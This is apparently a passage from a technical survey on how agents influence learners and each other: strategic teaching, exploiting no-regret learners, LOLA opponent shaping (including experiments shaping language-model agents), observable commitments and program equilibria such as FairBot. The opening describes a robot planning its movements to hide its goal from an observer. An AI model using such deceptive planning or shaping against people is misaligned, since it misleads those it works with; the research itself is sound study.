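A robot could use the same planning method to hide its goal. Only its reward would have to change, so that it gained when the observer was wrong. In either case, the robot models the observer more deeply than she models it, because she doesn't consider that it might be choosing its movements to influence what she believes.

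An observer who learned that a robot was taking a detour to show her its goal could trust the detour even more as a clue. But if the receiver in the ultimatum game learned why the first offer was so high, it would probably start refusing the low ones.

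## Influencing an agent that learns

The sender in the ultimatum game profited from what the receiver believed about it. Many agents hold no such beliefs about other players. They simply do more of what has worked so far, and a patient player can use this to train them. Consider this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

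Up is better for the row player by 1, whatever the column player does. A column player who expects Up should choose Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Up, Left), which gives the row player a payoff of 1.

Now suppose they play many times and the column player uses fictitious play. She chooses Right once she has seen Down more often than Up. If the row player always chooses Down, she learns to choose Right, and the row player gets 2 per round. The row player can do better by mixing. If it chooses Down with a probability *p* above 1/2, she still learns to choose Right, and the row player averages 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. As *p* falls towards 1/2, this approaches 2.5. Her average falls towards 0.5, which is half what she gets in equilibrium.

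Teaching the column player lowers the row player's score at first. Suppose she has already seen ten rounds of Up, and she started with a count of one for each action. The row player must choose Down eleven times before she switches, which can leave it 11 points behind what it would have earned by staying at the equilibrium. After one more Down, it can alternate between Up and Down indefinitely without her switching back, and it has made up the loss eight rounds after she first switched. If the row player expects the game to end before then, it would do better to stay at the equilibrium.

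### Strategic teaching

Economists call this strategic teaching. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games*, observed that most models of learning assume players respond only to their own past experience and ignore other people's payoffs. Their model includes both adaptive and sophisticated players. Adaptive players score each option by the payoffs it has earned or would have earned, and favour options with high scores. Sophisticated players anticipate how the adaptive ones will learn, and may teach them.

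Camerer and colleagues found that this mixture predicted people's behaviour better than a model with only adaptive players. It also did better than a version of the standard account of reputation, in which a player imitates a type it wants others to believe it is. For example, a high-cost shop might cut its prices to look like a low-cost one. In the teaching account, newcomers stay out because opening has gone badly for others.

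Teaching and equilibrium models often predict the same behaviour, so the data may not strongly support one over the other. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested a teaching model on 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions, in which people played trust and market-entry games for eight periods at a time. The teaching model fitted only modestly better than the equilibrium model.

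### How much a player can get from a learner

The answer depends on how the learner learns, particularly on its regret. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. If the row player chooses Down in 60 of 100 rounds and the column player always chooses Left, the column player earns 40. She would have earned 60 by always choosing Right, so her regret is 20. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

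A player's Stackelberg value is the most it could get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and letting the other player best respond. In the game above, it is 2.5. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that, under mild conditions, a player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The player only has to play something very close to the strategy it would have committed to, and the learner will find the best response without being told the strategy.

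In some games, a player can get more than this. The following example is theirs, with 0.1 in place of a payoff that they let shrink towards zero:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player wants to play Bottom when the learner plays Right. But if the row player commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If the row player plays Bottom half the time or less, its expected payoff when the learner plays Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

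Suppose instead that the row player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the best total so far. These are the totals that each action would have earned the learner:

| | After 500 rounds | After 550 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 50 | 0 | −450 |
| **Middle** | −500 | −450 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner chooses Left for about 550 rounds and then Right for the other 450. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it takes the whole second half to make up for its poor results in the first. The row player gets 2 in each round that the learner plays Right, and averages 0.9 over the whole game. The learner earns 0 in total, and has no regret because no single action would have earned more.

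Even so, the learner could have earned 450 more by choosing Middle every time it chose Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss, as the most the learner could have gained by replacing each action, everywhere it was used, with some other action. Deng and colleagues prove that a player can't average more than the Stackelberg value, in the long run, against a learner with no swap regret. This is because each action the learner chose must be close to a best response to the row player's mix of actions in the rounds where the learner chose it. Otherwise, the learner would have swap regret. The row player therefore does no better in those rounds than if it had committed to that mix.

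When the learner has only two actions, having no regret also means having no swap regret, so 2.5 is the limit against any no-regret learner in the first game. The Stackelberg value is also the limit in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, several popular no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, can be exploited because they nearly always choose the action with the best record.

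*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which the other player can get well above the Stackelberg value. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls learners with no swap regret "not manipulable", but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use the word differently. The row player can still teach such a learner to switch from Left to Right, though it can't get more than 2.5 by doing so. The protection may take a very long time to have its full effect, and games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions.

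These results assume that the row player knows the learner's payoffs. If it doesn't, it has to find the best commitment by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against learners who follow the action with the best record, but far more slowly against learners with no swap regret. The row player can also get less than the Stackelberg value when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two.

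### The extra term in LOLA

Opponent shaping applies the idea of teaching to AI systems that learn by making many small adjustments. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* with a method called LOLA.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of two agents, meaning the numbers that determine their strategies, and let *V*¹ and *V*² be their expected payoffs. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves its parameters a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. For agent 1, with step size δ, this is

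$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A LOLA agent considers what its payoff will be after agent 2 has taken her next step. It assumes that she is a naive learner with step size η, so her step is Δθ² = η∇_θ²*V*²(θ¹, θ²). If this step is small,

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

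Agent 1 can influence her step, because which changes pay off for her depends on θ¹. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ through her step gives the LOLA update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The second term, which is new, multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's strategy changes by how much agent 1 can alter the direction of that change. A full derivative would have a third term, because ∇_θ²*V*¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on shaping, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that keeping it was key to the method's stability.

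In the game with Up and Down, let *p* be the probability of Down and *q* the probability of Right. The payoffs are then *V*¹ = 1 + 2*q* − *p* and *V*² = 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq*. A naive row player always reduces *p*, because its payoff changes by −1 for each unit of *p*. The row player gains 2 for each unit of *q*, and each unit of *p* adds 2 to the column player's incentive to raise *q*, so the new term contributes 4η. The row player therefore moves towards Down only if

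$$-1 + 4\eta > 0,$$

which means that η must be above 1/4. If she learns more slowly than that, a LOLA agent never starts teaching her, even when it would pay in the long run, because it looks only one step ahead. If she learns faster, it carries on until it always plays Down. It then gets 2 per round instead of 2.5, because the formula assumes that more Down will bring more Right even when she already chooses Right every time.

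To calculate this update, agent 1 needs to know agent 2's current parameters, payoffs and step size, and that she learns by following her gradient. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating her parameters from her actions, but they still had to assume the rest. Agent 1 also assumes that she is naive, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped themselves.

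### Early results

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it scored 0 and the other scored −3. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

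When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, so the learner also gained from the LOLA agent's influence. Foerster and colleagues then tested an agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it got −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent got.

Access to the other agent's parameters made a clear difference in a harder test, the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets one point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate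 them.

### Shaping language models

Later methods avoid calculating the other agent's next step. The shaper plays against a learner while it updates many times, and is rewarded for its total payoff over the whole period. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updated its parameters after each episode. The shaper updated only after all five, and it saw a running tally of all the outcomes so far. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

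| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, each wants the other to swerve first. In Stag Hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Two ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its partner to hunt the stag in every run.

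Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode did not turn it into a shaper, so the tally alone doesn't explain these results. They arose partly because the opponents were poor learners. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 per round in this Prisoner's Dilemma, so a no-regret learner would have averaged about that or better in the long run, instead of 0.10. The experiment also used only one small model, which chose between two fixed words and couldn't negotiate.

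Other work uses shaping to make agents cooperate without leaving them open to exploitation. One method, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent scores its own actions. An action's advantage *A* is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified score for agent *i* at time *t* as

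$$A^{*}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{i,k}\Big)A_{j,t},$$

where β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the discount factor. If past actions have turned out well for *i*, the sum in brackets is positive and *i* favours actions that are good for the others. If they have turned out badly, it favours actions that hurt them. The formula works for any number of agents, but *i* has to estimate what is good for each of them.

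*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary training in social dilemmas made language models from several families greedy. Models trained with an adapted version of Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they resisted even agents trained to exploit them.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, present DUOS, a learning rule that was itself learned and that needs no information about the other agent once training is over. After each match, a neural network uses the agent's own record of play and payoffs to adjust the agent's strategy. They trained the network over "lifetimes" of 100 matches, 40% of them against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against opponents that nearly always made the same choice. They later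 added opponents trained to exploit it. DUOS had the highest average score across five games, ahead of methods that have access to their opponents' strategies or parameters. So far, the evidence for this comes only from the developers' own tournament.

Shaping can arise without a method designed to produce it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, a class that includes language models, against a wide variety of partners. The models learned to adapt to each partner during an episode, which left them open to extortion. When both sides could extort each other, they learned to cooperate.

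### Whether shaping breaks non-manipulability

Alon and colleagues call opponent shaping "a form of direct manipulation" because the shaper alters the learner's policy gradients, the directions in which she adjusts her strategy. They contrast this with indirect manipulation, which works through what the learner perceives. On this reading of opponent shaping, the learner's strategy is part of her model and the shaper changes it, so non-manipulability fails.

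The definition of a model in an interactive POMDP supports the opposite reading. A model includes a function from the agent's history to her actions. Suppose *j* starts with parameters θ₀ and revises them by a learning rule *L*. After a history *h*, her parameters are *L*(θ₀, *h*), and she acts on the strategy π that they determine:

$$f_j(h) = \pi_{L(\theta_0,\,h)}.$$

As she learns, this function stays the same and only *h* changes. In the game with Up and Down, the column player chooses Right if she has seen Down more often than Up, and she still follows that rule after the row player has trained her. For subintentional models like this one, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi update *j*'s model by adding each new observation to her history.

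Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, show that shaping beliefs and shaping parameters have the same mathematical structure. In both cases, the opponent has an internal state and a rule for updating it, and the shaper works out how its own behaviour will affect the next update. In their method the state is a belief updated by Bayes' rule, while in LOLA it is a set of parameters updated by a gradient step. Both work through what the opponent observes, so it would be odd to call belief shaping indirect and parameter shaping direct.

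They don't always work that way, however. One test is to hold everything that *j* observes fixed, vary what *i* does, and see whether *j* ends up with the same parameters. Suppose one row player chooses Down with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9, but by chance they make the same choices for 20 rounds. Fictitious play responds to both in the same way, and so does a language model that trains on the record of play. But in the exact version of LOLA, a naive learner calculates her gradient from the row player's actual probabilities, so her step, η(2*p* − 1), is four times as large for the second player even though she has seen the same moves.

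This violates non-observability because she is responding to the row player's strategy itself. A LOLA agent that reads her parameters also violates it. To violate non-manipulability, an agent would have to do something more, such as overwrite her parameters or change the gradient after her training program has calculated it. Shaping through play alone violates neither assumption.

Alon and colleagues' reading is still possible if *j*'s model includes only her current strategy and not the rule by which she revises it. But her model would then change whenever she revised her strategy, and the belief update requires that nothing in the model change except her history or her belief. A modeller who wants to use an interactive POMDP therefore has good reason to include the learning rule.

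When the opponent is a language model, it is less obvious what *j* should include. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, a training program adjusts the opponent's parameters between episodes. If *j* is the language model alone, the program changes *j* from outside, and the shaper influences *j* by influencing the program. If *j* also includes the program, *j* is learning from experience. Within an episode, the models that Weis and colleagues trained adapt to what has happened so far without changing their parameters, so this problem doesn't arise, but they can still be extorted.

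On any reading, a column player who only counts moves can't discount the row player's choices, even if the row player makes every one of them to influence that count. The woman with the notebook could at least discount a note that looked suspicious.

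## When preferences, commitments or programs can be observed

Teaching a learner takes time because she sees only the row player's choices and responds to them one by one. If she could see the row player's strategy, it could get much the same result at once. Interactive POMDPs exclude this because their agents cannot directly observe each other's models. But people and firms often make part of their plans visible, for instance by signing a contract or building a factory, and the owner of a program can publish its code.

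### Commitments that the other player sees imperfectly

In the earlier game with Up and Down, the row player gets 1 from Up and 0 from Down if the column player chooses Left, and 3 from Up and 2 from Down if she chooses Right. The column player gets 1 if she answers Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise.

If the row player moves first and the column player sees that move before choosing, the row player will choose Down and get 2, instead of the 1 it gets when they choose at the same time. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

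Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether this advantage survives if the second player occasionally misperceives the first player's move. Suppose the column player sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If she is certain that the row player will choose Down, she will assume she is mistaken whenever she sees Up, and play Right whatever she sees. The row player can then switch to Up and get 3, so choosing Down for certain isn't part of an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the row player chooses Up, the column player plays Left whatever she sees, and the row player gets 1. The argument works for any error rate above zero, and Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

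Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the game above, it works like this:

- The row player chooses Down with probability 0.99.
- The column player plays Right if she sees Down. If she sees Up, she plays Right about 49% of the time.

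When she sees Up, either the row player chose Down and she misread it (probability 0.99 × 0.01), or it chose Up and she read it correctly (probability 0.01 × 0.99). These probabilities are equal, so she is indifferent between Left and Right. Her own mixture makes the row player indifferent too, since either move gives the row player about 1.99. The game has an equilibrium of this kind as long as she misreads the move no more than a quarter of the time.

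The mixed equilibrium is slightly strange, because the row player has to break its commitment now and then to give the column player a reason to pay attention to the signal. But the pure equilibrium is strange as well, because the column player ignores a signal that is 99% accurate when she is certain of what the row player has done. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested a game similar to Bagwell's in four versions that differed in the quality of the signal, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

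In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with more players and found that even tiny noise in observation may eliminate some equilibria that exist with perfect observation. At least one of those equilibrium outcomes survives approximately, except when payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

A small cost of observing the leader's move can remove the advantage of committing first, just as noise can. If the column player is sure that the row player has chosen Down, she has no reason to pay to check, and if she doesn't check, the row player should choose Up. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard models of competition between firms, a small observation cost leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. It also finds that the advantage returns if the players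 are not fully rational.

This result doesn't extend to every game. Suppose looking costs 0.01 in the game above. In one equilibrium, the row player chooses Down 99% of the time, and the column player looks half the time and plays Right whenever she doesn't look. The row player then gets the full 2. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, similarly finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second player can pay to observe the first player's move more precisely.

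### Preferences that are sometimes visible

Seeing another agent's commitment reveals one of her moves, but seeing her preferences would reveal something about all of them. This can change which preferences are worth having.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a game. Each player chooses according to her preferences, which need not match the game's payoffs. For example, she might enjoy cooperating even when it lowers her payoff. But the payoffs determine which kinds of player become more common. When two players meet, each sees the other's preferences with probability *p*. An outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers with different preferences can enter and earn higher payoffs than the existing population.

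If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. If they always do, it must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. For outcomes in pure strategies, the first conclusion still holds when *p*, the probability that players see each other's preferences, is close to 0, and the second still holds when *p* is close to 1. A strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed strategy alone would earn less, is always stable when preferences are hidden. But if it is inefficient, an arbitrarily small chance that preferences are seen may make it unstable.

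The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone defects and gets 1. A few newcomers arrive who don't care about the outcome at all, so any way of playing is rational for them. They cooperate if they recognise another newcomer and otherwise defect. Against the existing population, they get 1 like everyone else. When two of them meet, there are three cases:

| | Probability | Average payoff |
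|---|---|---|
| **Both recognise each other** | *p*² | 3 |
| **Only one recognises the other** | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 2.5 |
| **Neither does** | (1 − *p*)² | 1 |

Their average payoff is

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2,$$

which is more than 1 for every *p* above zero. With *p* at 10%, it is 1.29. The newcomers therefore spread, however rarely they recognise each other.

The middle row matters most. When only one newcomer cooperates, it loses 1 compared with mutual defection, but its partner gains 4. In hi-lo, by contrast, a mismatch leaves both players with nothing. In a population that plays low, newcomers who choose high when they recognise each other earn an average of 1 − 2*p* + 11*p*², so they gain only if *p* is more than 2/11, or about 18%.

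In Dekel and colleagues' model, a player sees the other's preferences either perfectly or not at all. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal of those preferences, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signal arrives. One reason is that newcomers who can't reliably recognise each other will sometimes cooperate with people who defect. While newcomers are rare, they mostly meet members of the existing population, so even a few such mistakes can lose them more than they gain from each other.

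The model also assumes that preferences can't be faked. A player who looked like a newcomer but always defected would do even better.

### Programs that read each other

If a strategy is written as a computer program, others can see all of it by reading the code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on an observation he credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions a computer can carry out and a file it can read. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs can read each other's code, and then each chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

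For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program file is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the first player gets at most 1.

Defecting was the better choice in the original game because it didn't affect the other player's probability of cooperating. In the program game, a player who switches to a program that defects also changes what the other program does. Comparing the programs' texts doesn't require running either program, so there is no infinite regress.

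The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

The program's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of two programmers who have the same idea. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs will defect against each other. The players could agree on the exact text in advance,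 but this is difficult if they write their programs at different times or if the task is more complicated.

### What else becomes an equilibrium

Cooperation isn't the only new equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that they could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can:

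$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

Here *sᵢ* is player *i*'s strategy, *s₋ᵢ* the other players' strategies, and *uᵢ* player *i*'s payoff. If all the programs match, each plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player's payoff to its threat point.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1, because a player can always defect. Suppose the row player's program always cooperates and the column player's program cooperates 40% of the time. Each program switches to defecting if the other's code isn't as expected. The row player gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the column player gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. This is an equilibrium, because the row player would get at most 1 by submitting anything else.

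Other equilibria can leave everyone worse off than if the programs were unreadable. Suppose two shops each earn 3 a day, and each can block the other's deliveries, which costs the blocker 1 and its rival 3. In the ordinary game, neither has a reason to block, so both earn 3. The threat point is 0, which a shop earns if its rival always blocks its deliveries. Now suppose both submit a program that blocks the rival half the time if the two programs match, and all the time if they don't. Each earns 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. A shop that switched to any other program would earn at most 0, so this is also an equilibrium, although it is unclear why either shop would choose it in the first place.

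These results assume that the time spent reading and running the programs does not affect the players' payoffs. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allows more general programs than Tennenholtz did, but reduces the players' payoffs according to how long the programs take.

### Cooperation by proof

A program could cooperate with more partners if it considered what another program would do instead of how that program's code was written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that does this. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe how programs behave.

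When FairBot meets another FairBot, each is looking for a proof about what the other will do, and the other's choice depends on a similar search. It seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. To show that they cooperate, let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second one does, and write □*A* for "there is a proof of *A*". The argument has four steps:

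1. By the way the programs work, □*A* implies *B*, and □*B* implies *A*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) implies both *A* and *B*.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a system can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it can prove *X* itself.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so it can prove "*A* and *B*". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

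The two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each program acts on a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a rule for acting on a proof that the other will defect. They don't need the same code and can even be written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

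However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which makes an additional check. Before cooperating, it must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For this it needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against such a program only because no proof of its cooperation exists, and an inconsistent system would have a proof of everything. This table shows what each program in the left-hand column does:

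| | Against its own copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching program** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

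Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates, which may seem ungrateful, by comparing the program to a cold virus. The virus could in theory mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't, so one could describe it as cooperating. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

As defined above, FairBot isn't quite a program, since no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists. A version that checks only proofs up to some maximum length, such as a million characters, also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, but searching through all the proofs within that limit could take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the perfectly reliable exchange of code as artificial too. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not practical.

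### Cooperation by simulation

A much simpler approach is to run the other program and see what it does, but if both programs do this, they keep running each other and never finish. Oesterheld (2018) solves this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program usually called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result.

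When two such programs play each other, each simulation has a probability of ε of being the last, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. The chain has an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 9 if ε is 10%.

A larger ε makes the program faster but easier to exploit. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Oesterheld's later note gives an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. The calculation below uses the payoffs from earlier sections, where a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and is not taken from his papers.

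Consider first an opponent that always defects. The program cooperates with it with probability ε, and otherwise sees it defect and does the same. The opponent's payoff is

$$5\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon.$$

Cooperating would bring 3, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2.

An opponent that randomises can do better. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q*. It can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and its random choice there is independent of its choice in the real game. The program therefore cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent's expected payoff is

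$$U(q) = 3qc + (1-q)(1+4c) = 1 + 4\varepsilon + (3-5\varepsilon)q - (1-\varepsilon)q^2.$$

At *q* = 1 this is 3, the payoff from full cooperation. The curve bends downwards, so no other value of *q* is better as long as the slope at *q* = 1 is not negative. That slope is 1 − 3ε, so no randomised deviation gains anything if ε is at most 1/3. Above this, the opponent can profit by defecting occasionally:

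| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Best probability of cooperating | Payoff from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 3.13 |

The gap between 1/3 and 1/2 comes from the payoff of 5. When one player defects and the other cooperates, their payoffs total 5, which is more than 4, the average of their totals under mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Oesterheld's payoffs, both figures are 4, so *U* is a straight line and the limit of 2/3 applies to all opponents. In either case, ε can be large enough to keep the computation short, with an average of two simulations per chain when ε is 1/3.

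Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. For the program, the other player's "last move" is what that player did one level further down the chain of simulations. He turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game in the same way. In those repeated games, the probability of another round is 1 − ε.

The method is hard to extend to three players, because each program would have to simulate the other two. Each simulation would then lead to 2(1 − ε) more on average. With ε at 10%, that is 1.8, and the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this a "hydra" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They generalise the method and show that programs that share a source of random numbers can reach a much wider range of outcomes, including with more than two players.

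Programs that simulate their opponent can also cooperate with programs that look for proofs about it. When the ε-grounded program meets FairBot, it will cooperate if FairBot does, whether or not it runs the simulation. FairBot can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that the ε-grounded program will cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. PrudentBot must accept a proof that its opponent would defect against such a program with at least some threshold probability, no higher than 1 − ε. With that change, Oesterheld shows, any pair of these programs cooperates. The copy-matching program, by contrast, cooperates with none of them.

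### Paying to simulate another player

In the games above, both players can read or run each other's programs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some of its payoff to do so. A simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, and the simulating player then chooses its best response.

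Simulation helps most when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Suppose an investor can trust a manager with some money or walk out. If the investor walks out, both get 0. If the investor trusts the manager and she acts honestly, both get 1. If she acts dishonestly, she gets 2 and the investor loses 1. Without simulation, the manager would act dishonestly, so the investor walks out.

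Now suppose the investor can simulate the manager at a cost of 0.1. If the investor always did this, the manager would always be honest, but then the investor would have no reason to pay for the simulation. In equilibrium, the investor simulates half the time and otherwise trusts her without checking, and the manager is honest 90% of the time. Dishonesty earns her 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so on average it pays the same as honesty. The investor gets 0.8 on average and the manager gets 1, so both do better than before. As the cost of simulation falls, the manager becomes more honest, but the investor simulates just as often.

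Kovařík and colleagues also show that simulation can leave both players worse off. This can happen when one player will take part only if the other can't predict her. Suppose *j* can stay home, in which case both players get 0, or play a guessing game with *i*. She picks heads or tails and *i* guesses which. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets −1. Without simulation, each wins half the time and gets 1 on average, so *j* plays.

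If *i* can simulate the other player at a cost of 0.1, it can win every time, so she would rather stay at home. In equilibrium, *i* simulates her half the time and she plays only 5% of the time. Her expected payoff is 0 and *i*'s is 0.05, whereas both would get 1 if simulation were impossible. Player *i* would gain by giving up the ability to simulate, but only if she could be sure that it had done so. In this game, simulation leaves both players worse off at any cost below 2.

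Kovařík and colleagues show that determining whether simulation can make both players better off in a given game is computationally hard in general.

### Tournaments and language models

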